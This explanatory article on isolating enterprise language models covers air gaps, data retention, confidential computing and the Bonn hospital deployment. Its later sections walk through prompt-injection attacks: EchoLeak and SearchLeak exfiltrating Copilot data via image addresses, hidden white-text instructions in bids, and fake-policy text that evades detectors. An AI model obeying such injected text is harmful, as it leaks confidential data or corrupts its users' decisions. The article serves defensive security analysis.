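# Air-gapping and specialised models as containment for enterprise generative AI

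## What an air gap and a specialised model are

Large language models are programs that generate text, and organisations use them to draft, summarise and search documents. Many of the documents most worth searching are confidential. Companies, hospitals and government departments that want to use the models with such documents often rely on two measures. One is an air gap, which means that the system has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks. The other is a specialised model, which its makers have trained, cut down or restricted to perform one task or serve one domain, whereas a general model responds to almost any request.

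Armed forces, stock exchanges and operators of industrial plants ran air-gapped computers long before language models existed. Unlike a conventional database, which executes the queries its programmers allowed for, a language model behind the gap takes instructions in ordinary prose, and any document in its input can contain prose that looks like an instruction. How much an air gap and a specialised model protect against this depends on how the system is put together.

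### Inside an enterprise language-model system

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. An inference server loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors. It then takes in a text, calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights don't change while the model runs, so the model itself stores nothing from a conversation, and any record that remains was saved by other software.

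The input text is called the prompt, and the user's question is often the smallest part of it. The developer's standing instructions usually come first. Retrieval software then searches the organisation's documents and adds the passages that match the question. The developer may also connect the model to tools, such as functions that query a database or send an email. The surrounding software runs a tool when the model outputs a request in the right format. A model that can read data and take actions through tools is called an agent. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, points out that the user of a plain chatbot fully controls what the model receives. Retrieval and tools end that control, because other people wrote the documents.

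All these pieces reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The attack is indirect when the text arrives through a document, email, web page or tool result. In an example from Moia and colleagues, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and it can take effect when an assistant that manages the recipient's mailbox summarises the message.

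University Hospital Bonn runs a system with most of these parts. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes it in unusual detail. The system runs on a single server with eight graphics processors. Proxies control access, users type questions into a chat page, an inference server runs the model, and monitoring software tracks the other components. The trial used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The system is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees and handles non-anonymised patient data.

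The hospital still had to protect confidentiality after keeping the data in the building, because prompts, chat histories and server logs form a new store of sensitive material that needs its own access rules and deletion dates. Bonn's data protection officer allowed the hospital to keep chats for at most 30 days.

### Air gap and logical isolation

CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data moves "only manually, under human control". Data can therefore still cross the gap through people, who have to carry in the model, the software updates and the documents, and usually carry out the results.

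People use "air gap" more loosely than its definition allows. TechTarget, a technology publisher, lists "logical air gaps" as a type of air gap, meaning systems that share a network but are kept apart by measures such as encryption and access control. "Logical isolation" is a clearer name, because firewall rules and configuration enforce the separation on equipment that could physically connect to other networks. A buyer who sees "air-gapped" in a brochure can't tell from the word alone whether the system is physically or only logically isolated.

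The Bonn service is logically isolated. Staff reach it over the hospital's internal network, and firewall rules on the server block egress, meaning traffic or data that leaves the protected network, with narrow exceptions for services such as the staff login directory. Because the server is still physically connected, an administrator who mistypes a rule, or an attacker who takes over the host machine, could open a route to the internet. To guard against this, the hospital's engineers set up automated tests that try to reach public addresses from inside the system, and the software shuts itself down if a forbidden route opens.

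*AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a talk at the Devoxx developers' conference, describes a language-model service running in production under stricter conditions, in an air-gapped defence environment with no internet, cloud interfaces or other external services. The developers could use only models that run locally and tools that work offline, and they kept people involved to catch false output.

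### Small, domain-trained, restricted

"Specialised" is a slippery word in this field, because people use it for properties that need not go together.

A small model has fewer weights and runs on cheaper hardware, but it can still be a general model. Nowak and colleagues mention OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which have less than a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's weights and can sometimes fit on a single graphics processor. Neither is limited to radiology or any other subject.

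A domain-trained model has had extra training on material from one field, such as law, medicine or a company's own records. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Few organisations could train a model from scratch, because doing so is expensive and, as Moia and colleagues note, private data alone is generally too scarce. A domain-trained model can be very large, and training it on purchasing contracts does not by itself remove its ability to write a poem or follow a stray command. Models can also memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them later, so a model fine-tuned on a company's own records may need as much protection as the records.

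Restricting a component to one task means limiting what it can take in, put out or set in motion. If the surrounding software accepts only "meets the specification" or "does not meet it" from a model and discards everything else, the component cannot print a price list, however large and general the model inside it is. Many restrictions are much softer. In Bonn's one-week trial in July 2025, 22 radiologists worked from ten ready-made prompts for jobs such as translating a report or correcting its grammar. The prompts steered people towards certain tasks, but the model behind them was still a general one.

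Organisations often narrow a model's task mainly to improve quality, and security is a secondary concern. None of the 13 radiologists who used the grammar prompt reported a critical error, defined as one that could harm a patient if uncorrected. Three of the 16 who had the model draft a report's conclusions reported at least one. These numbers are small and include only the errors that busy doctors noticed, but as expected, the model did better when it had a text to stay close to.

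### Why organisations adopted the two measures

In April 2023, engineers at Samsung Electronics uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT, which made many other companies nervous. No attacker was involved, and it never became clear what the code contained. According to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, an engineer wanted the chatbot to check the code for technical errors. On 1 May, Samsung issued a memo banning such tools at one of its biggest divisions. Bloomberg News reviewed the memo, and its report appears in The Star's *Samsung bans staff’s AI use after spotting ChatGPT data leak* (2023).

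Samsung said it was worried about losing control of its data, which is hard to retrieve or delete from an outside company's servers and might be exposed to other users. Moia and colleagues cite a similar exposure, in which a fault in ChatGPT's open-source components revealed users' names, email addresses and payment details. In a survey inside Samsung, 65% of respondents had called the tools a security risk. The ban covered company computers, tablets, phones and internal networks. Staff who used chatbots on their own devices were told to keep company information out of them and could be fired if they didn't. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup were among the banks that had banned or restricted ChatGPT that February.

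Samsung described the ban as temporary and began building its own tools. In June 2026 its consumer-device division began to allow ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reported. The in-house platform, Gauss, stayed in use because it connects to the company's internal systems. The chip division had no date yet for allowing the outside tools. Ten days later OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, which as worded includes the chip division's Korean staff. Samsung had become the standard warning against outside chatbots, but it now buys business versions of them with data protection and access controls. For much of its office work, it evidently considers these an acceptable alternative to isolation for managing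 the risk of careless pasting.

A hospital that uses a cloud model must send text outside its network, which raises problems under privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Nowak and colleagues report that hospitals in many countries do not allow outside language models to process clinical data at all. Even for its isolated system, the hospital in Bonn needed agreement from management, the data protection and information security officers, the compliance department and the works council.

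Classified material is kept on its own networks, and AI companies are now agreeing to deploy their systems there. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that will deploy their systems on the US military's "Impact Level" 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level and level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). OpenAI and Google do not let outsiders download their leading models, so these agreements suggest that a customer with enough bargaining power can get closed models onto protected networks too.

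Ordinary manufacturers and hospitals have less bargaining power, and capable open-weight models made air-gapped AI practical for them. Better hardware and inference software helped, as did quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a big model fits in less memory. Suppliers now sell isolation and specialisation together. In June 2026 NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presented a product from the software company Palantir that runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in air-gapped government systems, where agencies can train them further on their own data. NVIDIA promises "frontier capabilities" from this arrangement, but it also sells the processors, so the promise needs outside testing. The product is still good evidence that suppliers see a market for combining isolation with specialisation.

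### A bid assistant and its adversaries

For example, a manufacturer that buys parts from many suppliers might run an assistant built on an open-weight model on a server behind an air gap. Suppliers send bid documents, which an employee copies onto the isolated network. The assistant retrieves passages from the bids and from the manufacturer's confidential price files, which record what it paid in the past, what rival bidders have quoted and the most it is willing to pay. It then drafts a recommendation for a buyer in the purchasing department, who decides.

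This ordinary setup puts text by outsiders in the same prompt as the company's secrets. The assistant must read the bids to be useful, and the bidders have a financial interest in the outcome. Nowak and colleagues argue that an agent confined to internal clinical databases has a lower risk of prompt injection because it works on trusted data. That argument may hold in a hospital, but it fails here because the bids are not trusted data.

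The outside attacker in this example may well be one of the bidders. A bidder has no account on the network and never touches its server, but writes every word of a document that the assistant will process.

The model supplier is whoever trained the weights, or altered them or the accompanying software before they reached the manufacturer. A dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as the name of a favoured bidder.

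An insider has a legitimate account and misuses it, perhaps to read another department's price files or to bias the decision towards a friend's company. A careless employee means no harm and is an adversary only in a loose sense. But Samsung's leak came from careless employees, and a defence that works only against malice would not have stopped it.

### What counts as protection

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality from integrity. Confidentiality means that data reaches only those allowed to see it. Integrity means that unauthorised people cannot corrupt data or actions. Moia and colleagues sort their catalogue of threats by these two goals and by availability, meaning whether the system works at all. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same three goals to plan its security controls for AI assistants and agents.

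For the bid assistant, confidentiality fails if one supplier learns another's price, or if an employee without permission does. The first would involve exfiltration across the company's boundary, but the second can happen inside it. Integrity fails if a hidden sentence in a bid moves that bid to the top of the recommendation. This doesn't require any data to leave the building, so the manufacturer could sign the wrong contract even if the air gap holds.

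Defences also differ in the kind of assurance they give. A guarantee makes an event impossible under stated assumptions. If the assistant's server has no connection to any outside network, no prompt can make it send the price files to a website. This holds only if the assumptions do, for example that nobody has plugged in a phone with a data connection. Bonn's monitoring recorded no outside connections during the trial week. This is reassuring, but it does not guarantee that none can occur. Any guarantee depends on the firewall rules and the machine that enforces them.

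Other defences, such as training a model to ignore instructions inside documents, reduce a risk without removing it. Researchers measure the effect of this training by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a given test. Even a low rate can leave a high chance of success over repeated attempts. If an injected instruction works 1% of the time, a bidder who makes a hundred independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real probability could be lower, because the manufacturer can limit the number of attempts and a buyer may notice odd recommendations. It could also be higher, because attempts are not independent when an attacker learns from each failure.

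## How an isolated language-model service is built

Organisations can isolate a language model to different degrees. At one extreme, employees send text to a public service. At the other, the model runs on machines with no connection to any outside network. The arrangements in between differ in what leaves the organisation and whom the organisation has to trust.

| Arrangement | What leaves the organisation | Who must be trusted | Which route is closed |
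|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Prompts, including any retrieved passages; the supplier usually stores them for a time | The model supplier, its staff and its security | Plain reading of the text on its way to the supplier |
| Hosted service with no data retention | The same text, which the supplier deletes after responding | The supplier, to delete as promised | Later access to stored text, for example through a theft or a court order |
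| Confidential computing | The same text, readable only inside protected hardware | The chip makers, the software inside the protected area and whoever guards the machines | Reading by the cloud operator's administrators and software |
| Private cloud network | The same text, over a private link to a cloud company | The cloud company and, for some models, the model supplier | Travel over the public internet |
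| On-premises server with filtered egress | Nothing, except through listed exceptions | The organisation's administrators, its firewall and the machines that the exceptions lead to | Network connections to the model supplier and to outside attackers |
| Physically disconnected system | Only what people carry out | The people who carry data across | All network connections |

This order is approximate because the arrangements protect against different people. Confidential computing hides text from the company that owns the machines. A private cloud network keeps text off the public internet, but that company can still read it. A customer can use both.

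### Hosted services and what they keep

If the manufacturer ran its bid assistant on a public service, the assistant would send passages from the price files to the model's supplier in its prompts. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the supplier's machines normally decrypt it before the model processes it. OpenAI does not train its models on text that customers send through its programming interface (API) unless they opt in. But by default it keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

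A supplier may have to keep stored text longer than its own deletion rule allows. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve user data during a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. According to OpenAI, the newspaper wanted it to keep even deleted chats and API content that it would normally have erased within 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that in November the company was also fighting an order to hand over 20 million consumer conversations. The handover did not affect business or API customers, but a customer's contract with a supplier cannot prevent a court from ordering access to whatever the supplier has stored.

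Hosted services can also leak text that nobody stores for long. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe two such leaks in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of the security of these services. The first comes from caching. Many suppliers briefly cache the processed beginnings of prompts so that the next prompt with the same beginning runs faster. If customers share this cache, one of them can time the responses to test guesses about another's prompt. An audit of 17 API providers in late 2024 found prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users. The second leak comes from network traffic. Some services sent each token in its own encrypted packet, and the packet's size revealed the token's length. From these lengths alone, researchers reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and inferred the topic of 55%.

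Under zero data retention, the supplier promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The preservation order did not affect OpenAI customers with this arrangement because the company had none of their data to preserve. However, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company still retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. It also receives limited safety signals. A system it previewed in August 2026 looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays on customer-controlled infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer holds, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

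Anthropic chose a different default for its most capable Claude models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and responses to be kept for at least 30 days, even when customers reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Like OpenAI, the company says some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. As of November 2026, eligible customers could get zero retention for their own internal applications for a limited time, and Anthropic was introducing a way to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. An organisation that insists on zero retention has to check the terms for each model, because the supplier's general policy may not cover the most capable one.

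### Confidential computing

Even with zero retention, the operator's administrators on an ordinary rented server can read whatever is in memory, including text the model is processing. Confidential computing uses the hardware to prevent this.

The processor sets aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never has. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this extends to language models. The customer's software runs in an encrypted virtual machine on an Intel processor. Encryption also covers traffic between the virtual machine and the graphics processors, and among the graphics processors. Before sending anything confidential, the customer's computer requests an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what software it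 has loaded. If the signature traces back to the chip maker and the software is the expected version, the customer sends the text.

The level of protection depends on the chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 processors encrypt data on its way from the main processor but leave it unencrypted in their own memory. Direct traffic between H100s is also unprotected, so a secure setup has to send it through the host machine. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the data in memory and the direct traffic between chips.

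Confidential computing slows a well-configured system only slightly, so speed alone is a weak reason to refuse it. Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, ran the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured systems generated text about 1–3% more slowly, while standard software lost 30–40% of its speed. Much of the difference arises because encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each command that the main processor sends to the graphics processor. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands into one recorded sequence reduced the slowdown to 4%. Zhou and colleagues cite a separate measurement on the H100 generation of graphics processors, which showed a slowdown of less than 7% for most requests.

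The speed tests assumed that the protection works. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated it with a device that they built for under $1,000 and attached to a server's memory. They extracted a key that Intel's attestations depend on. The key let them vouch for software that was running without protection, and they also passed NVIDIA's attestation check. Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors, do not promise that their products will stop such physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

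This attack requires physical access to the machine, so confidential computing still protects against a cloud company's remote administrators. But as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, the customer has to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. The machines' location therefore matters a good deal, because a valid attestation from an unknown operator's server gives less assurance than one from a guarded data centre. This is especially important because, as *πCreds* (2026) notes, many companies now offer language models in hardware-isolated environments.

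Customers of a hosted model can't add this protection themselves. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that every hardware or cryptographic one needs the provider's cooperation. Some cryptographic methods avoid the need to trust the hardware by running the model on text that no single machine can read, but they are far too slow for office work. One such system took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-weight model.

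### Private cloud networks

A private cloud network is a section of a cloud company's network that one customer controls. The customer can run an open-weight model on rented machines there, or use a private link to a model that the cloud company hosts. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers such a link to its model service, Bedrock. With this link, the customer's machines don't need an internet gateway or public addresses, but the prompts still go to AWS, whose staff run the accounts that hold the models. AWS gives model suppliers no access to these accounts, their logs or customers' prompts.

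The private link doesn't determine who may keep a copy of the data. AWS's *Data retention* describes three main settings. Under "none", AWS stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's supplier. Under "default", AWS may keep data, depending on the model, but does not share it with the supplier. Under "provider_data_share", AWS may both keep the data and share it with the supplier if the model requires this. As of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 normally accepted only "provider_data_share", so Anthropic could keep a prompt for up to 30 days even if it was sent from a private network over a private link.

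AWS at least makes the choice visible. If a customer has chosen "none" and an employee calls a model that requires sharing, AWS blocks the request. Administrators can also prevent anyone in the organisation from choosing another setting.

### On-premises and disconnected systems

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own server does not need to send prompts to a supplier. It also knows which model it is running, whereas customers of hosted services often have to take this on trust. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models in mid-2024. The output from 11 of the 31 access points tested differed statistically from that of the weights Meta had released.

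An organisation that hosts a model locally also has to filter outbound network traffic to keep its data in. The chat software, the inference server and their many open-source components could all send data out if the network allows it.

A physically disconnected system has no outside connection to filter, but everything the service needs must already be inside. TrueFoundry, which sells software for such installations, lists several requirements, including local copies of the model, the software packages and the search database. Its updates arrive on signed physical media, monthly to quarterly. According to tianpan.co (2026), replacing a model is a configuration change in a cloud service, but behind an air gap staff have to move 10 to 400 gigabytes on encrypted media or through a data diode, a device that passes data in one direction only. They must also repeat the security review and record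 who handled the files. The tools for testing the new model may stop working too, because many call another company's model over the internet to grade the output.

### What sellers call air-gapped

This work and the delays are good reasons to check what a seller means by "air-gapped". Tal (2025) admits in *What It Really Takes to Be Air-Gapped*, a post on the blog of coding-assistant seller Tabnine, that companies use the term loosely as they "reframe cloud-native tools for security-conscious markets". Shakudo, another vendor, defines an air-gapped deployment as one inside a network with no path to the public internet. A server with its network cables still connected could meet this definition if it were behind strict firewall rules.

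Other uses of "air-gapped" are further from the physical meaning. AWS sells a "logically air-gapped vault" for backups, held in an account that AWS owns. Locai offers a fully air-gapped mode for its language-model software. In the ordinary mode, the product automatically sends a request to the cloud if the local device lacks computing power, although Locai promises on the same page that data never leaves the device. A buyer who chose the wrong mode could end up with something close to a hosted service. Buyers learn more by asking the seller to list every connection the product can make, including those for updates, licence checks and support, than by asking whether it is air-gapped.

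### Inside the Bonn system

University Hospital Bonn published its design and software, so outsiders can examine both in detail. Nowak and colleagues divided the system into three network zones on one server. Each component runs in a container, a package that separates a program from others on the same machine.

A radiologist's question enters through the ingress zone. The browser connects to a proxy over the hospital's internal network or through a VPN (an encrypted link into that network from elsewhere). The proxy passes only permitted connections to the chat software.

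The chat software and the inference server are in the internal zone, which has no gateway (a machine that forwards traffic to other networks). The inference server can receive a prompt from the chat software and return a response, but it has no route to any website.

The optional egress zone lets the system reach the few outside services it needs. One is the hospital's central directory, which holds the user accounts needed for login. The directory also records who has completed the AI training course that users must take before they can log in. A dedicated proxy carries the login queries. The engineers restricted this traffic to one exact private network address, and the proxy checks the directory server's certificate before it uses the connection. Nowak and colleagues call such exceptions to the isolation "airlocks".

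Firewall rules on the host machine also enforce the separation. If an administrator attached the inference server to the wrong network, the rules should still block its traffic to outside addresses. They filter the traffic that the host forwards for the containers and cover both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and IPv6, so a program cannot escape the filter by switching from one to the other.

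The automated tests try to reach public addresses, compare the firewall rules and pinned exceptions with the intended ones, confirm that the entrance rejects connections not on its list, and check that each container is attached only to the networks it should be. They also check that the automatic shutdown works. Nowak and colleagues designed the tests to be repeatable, so that a test fails if an update weakens a rule.

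The shutdown sacrifices availability for confidentiality. A mistake in a firewall rule can leave radiologists without their assistant, but the system does not keep running with an open route. Some data could still escape before the shutdown, so it limits the damage from a fault but may not prevent it entirely.

### The pilot and its limits

The server has eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights would not fit even at one byte each, so the engineers quantised them. The network design does not depend on this model, and the hospital's published software also includes settings for smaller models that run on a single consumer graphics card.

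In the one-week pilot, the 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, gave the system median ratings of 10 out of 10 for stability, 9 for ease of use and 7 for speed. Responses typically began after about three seconds and continued at about 25 tokens per second. Nowak and colleagues attribute the lower speed rating to the old server, whose graphics processors exchange data slowly.

The median quality rating was 9.5 for translation (which only two people had tried), 8.5 for grammar correction and 6 for drafting a report's conclusions. Participants saw great potential in diagnostic coding, where the model suggests standard codes for a patient's conditions, but found that checking the codes took about as long as looking them up. Two of the 18 who asked the model to review a report's content noticed at least one critical error.

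The pilot is decent evidence that a hospital can run a large model on its own hardware and that doctors will find uses for it. It is weaker evidence about heavy use, because the busiest hour brought only 40 requests and the server never handled more than two at once. The service is now open to more than 10,000 employees.

The system passed all its automated tests, which shows that it was configured as the engineers intended, but a skilled attacker would look for routes they had not thought to test. The hospital's information security officer required a live audit before approval, but Nowak and colleagues report no trial in which security specialists tried to break in or get data out. The week without outside connections is not a substitute for such a trial, because the 22 doctors using the system were cooperative.

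The design does assume that some component may already be hostile. Nowak and colleagues list five threats and the main defences against each:

- Against model weights or loading code that contain hidden malicious instructions, they rely on the internal network and the egress filter.
- Against malware in open-source components, they rely on the firewall and the monitoring.
- An attacker might try to smuggle data through the login exception, which is why they pinned its address and gave it its own proxy.
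- An attacker might take over the chat software and then try to seize the host. The defences are a hardened entrance, minimal privileges for each container and, again, restricted egress.
- To stop the theft of passwords and encryption keys, the system holds them in memory and limits where programs can write files.

The common aim is to make a hostile program harmless by blocking its communication with the outside. This works against data theft, because a malicious model can't send patient records to its maker if the server has no network route to the maker.

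The list omits two threats specific to a shared language-model service. One is prompt injection, which Nowak and colleagues discuss only as a risk for future agents. The other is a leak between users, for example when one employee sees another's chats or gets information from the model that only a different department may read. An egress filter does not stop such a leak, because both users are inside the network. The list is a selection, so the hospital may have considered these threats, and the chat software does have user accounts. But the published tests focus on the network and provide no evidence about either threat.

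The exceptions to Bonn's logical isolation are few and carefully made. They are probably worth having in a hospital, because separate passwords for 10,000 people would create other risks, but they mean that the isolation depends on more than one machine.

### What isolation guarantees

Isolation provides a narrow but strong guarantee that no network path leads from the service to the model's supplier or to an outside attacker. The guarantee applies only if the configuration holds and the organisation has accounted for every exception.

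The configuration works only if the firewall rules stay correct through every update and the organisation keeps control of the machine that enforces them. Automated tests like Bonn's can detect mistakes in the rules soon after someone makes them.

Counting the exceptions is harder, because a path can run through several machines. One way to find these paths is to draw every machine as a dot and every permitted connection as a line, then look for any chain of lines that leads outside. At Bonn, one line runs from the chat software to the directory server. If that server copied its records to a cloud service, the chain would reach the internet, even though the pinned address is private. Other lines run to the computers where staff read the model's responses. Many office computers can also open websites, and the firewall on the model's server does not control what they do. An outside attacker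 who took over such a computer or stole a VPN login would also have a path in.

Physical disconnection removes most of these assumptions. Without a cable or wireless link, there is no firewall rule to mistype or pinned address to check. The organisation still has to confirm that the system is disconnected, make sure nobody adds a connection later, and keep track of what people carry across by hand.

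For the bid assistant, either kind of isolation would stop the model's supplier from receiving the price files over the network, but it would not keep the bidders' documents away from the model.

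## What prompt injection can do inside an isolated system

An isolated assistant still has to read text from outsiders, such as a supplier's bid, and this text reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the company's own instructions. Chat software labels the developer's instructions and the user's question with special tokens, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But these labels work by changing the probabilities of the next token, and every sentence of the bid changes them too. No step in the calculation prevents a supplier's sentence from having the same effect as an instruction from the company.

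Attackers can also imitate the labels in ordinary words. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tests defences against such attacks, gives an example from a model that its developers had trained to keep instructions and data apart. The successful text began like a new set of system instructions. It then explained that the software expected the answer to start with a certain word, and the model complied.

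### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes visitors' input directly into the text of its queries, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a blank in it and sends the visitor's input separately, as the value for the blank. The database engine never runs that value as a command, even if it contains SQL.

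David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which enforces a database engine's separation of data from instructions. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark untrusted text, scan it for attacks or train the model to prefer real instructions, but these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

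This argument applies to how current models work, and David C says only that its conclusion is likely. Someone may yet build a model that processes instructions and data through separate channels. The argument also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. A model without a firm boundary between instructions and data could still resist nearly every attempt, so the success rate has to be measured in tests.

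David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges misuses. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so its developers should assume that it will sometimes obey the attacker and plan for that. If the model can use tools, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

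### Two thefts from Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and meetings. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built an attack on it that they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the steps of the attack.

The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email to an employee of the target company. Microsoft screened such text with a classifier for prompt injections, so the researchers worded their instructions as a request to the human recipient, for example to compile confidential project files for compliance reasons. They also included an instruction not to mention the email, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source. The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot about an internal matter, when the retrieval software puts it into the prompt together with the company's own documents.

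Copilot could not send emails, so the attack used a web link to get the stolen data out. The injected instructions made the model write the link into its response, with the most sensitive details from the prompt inside the link's address. Opening such a link sends the whole address, including those details, to the server it names. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed a variant that lists the address separately at the end of the text.

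At this point the employee would still have had to click. The researchers removed this step by having the model present the address as an image address, because a browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page. The browser blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside pages to preview them, and this service passed the request on to the attacker's server.

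Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a product in commercial use, although there is no sign that anyone other than the Aim Labs researchers exploited it.

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of Copilot's enterprise search by much the same route, as its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website that contained a search query written by the attacker. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so the attack needed no hostile document. It then searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email, which could contain a login code, into an image address. Microsoft's software converted responses into harmless plain text only once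 they were finished, but the browser displayed the response as the model generated it and requested the image before the conversion. The trusted go-between this time was Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address to analyse the picture.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 that reflects a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. It records no exploitation. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and customers did not need to install anything.

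The two cases show how a list of permitted destinations can fail. Microsoft's browser policy blocked the attacker's server both times, but a permitted service fetched the address on the attacker's behalf. The exceptions in a server's firewall can fail in the same way.

### Where the chain breaks behind an air gap

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, identified three conditions that this kind of theft requires. The assistant must have access to private data, read untrusted content, and have some way of sending information out. Copilot met all three because it had access to the employee's files, read the attacker's email, and could send data out through the image request.

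The bid assistant meets the first two conditions by design, and an air gap removes the last one. If EchoLeak were replayed on the assistant, with a bid in place of the email, the air gap would take effect only late in the attack.

| Stage | EchoLeak in Copilot | The same attack on the air-gapped bid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text arrives | The attacker emails an employee | Works: an employee copies the bid onto the isolated network |
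| Retrieval | Copilot retrieves the email with internal documents | Works: the assistant retrieves the bid with the price files |
| The model follows the hidden instruction | It collects sensitive details | Works, as often as it would with the same model and software elsewhere |
| The data goes into an image address | The address appears in the response | Works: the address, with prices in it, reaches the buyer's screen |
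| The browser requests the image | The request leaves the company | **Fails: no network route leads to the address** |
| A trusted service relays the request | Teams contacts the attacker's server | Fails: the browser can't reach any such service |

The model obeys the bidder, but the attack then fails because the air gap keeps the price files in the building. The buyer sees a broken image. This protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack or the quality of the model.

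A firewall around the model's server gives less protection than the table suggests. In EchoLeak, the image request came from the employee's computer, so the server that ran the model never had to contact the attacker. The same could happen in a logically isolated system such as Bonn's if the computers on which staff read responses can also open websites. The browser would fetch the image and send the data out without breaking any rule on the model's server. Nowak and colleagues tested outbound connections from inside the containers, so their tests would not reveal this route. Whether it exists depends on the chat page's settings and the hospital's web filter. An organisation can close it by stopping the chat page from loading outside images, or by putting the computers on which people read responses behind the gap too.

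### What a bidder can still do

Willison's conditions are about theft, but a bidder may not need to steal anything. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to check whether CVs meet a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV with an instruction for the model to approve it for interview. The candidate only wants a better result from a decision made inside the company.

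A supplier can also hide instructions in a bid by setting them in white type on a white page. The buyer won't see them, but the software that extracts the text for the model will pick them up. The supplier could simply tell the model to rank its bid first. A cleverer supplier could write that, under the manufacturer's revised purchasing policy, bids without a five-year warranty count as non-compliant, knowing that no other bidder offers one. Successful attacks often look like this. Nasr and colleagues print one that got past a commercial injection detector by citing a made-up company policy that required every calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain file. It contains nothing obviously hostile, and a detector that flagged every mention of company policy would be useless in an office.

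The buyer then receives a recommendation with reasons. Bids are often close, so a ranking that favours the wrong supplier may look sensible. The manufacturer could catch it by having someone score the bids without the assistant, but this would bring back the work the assistant was supposed to save.

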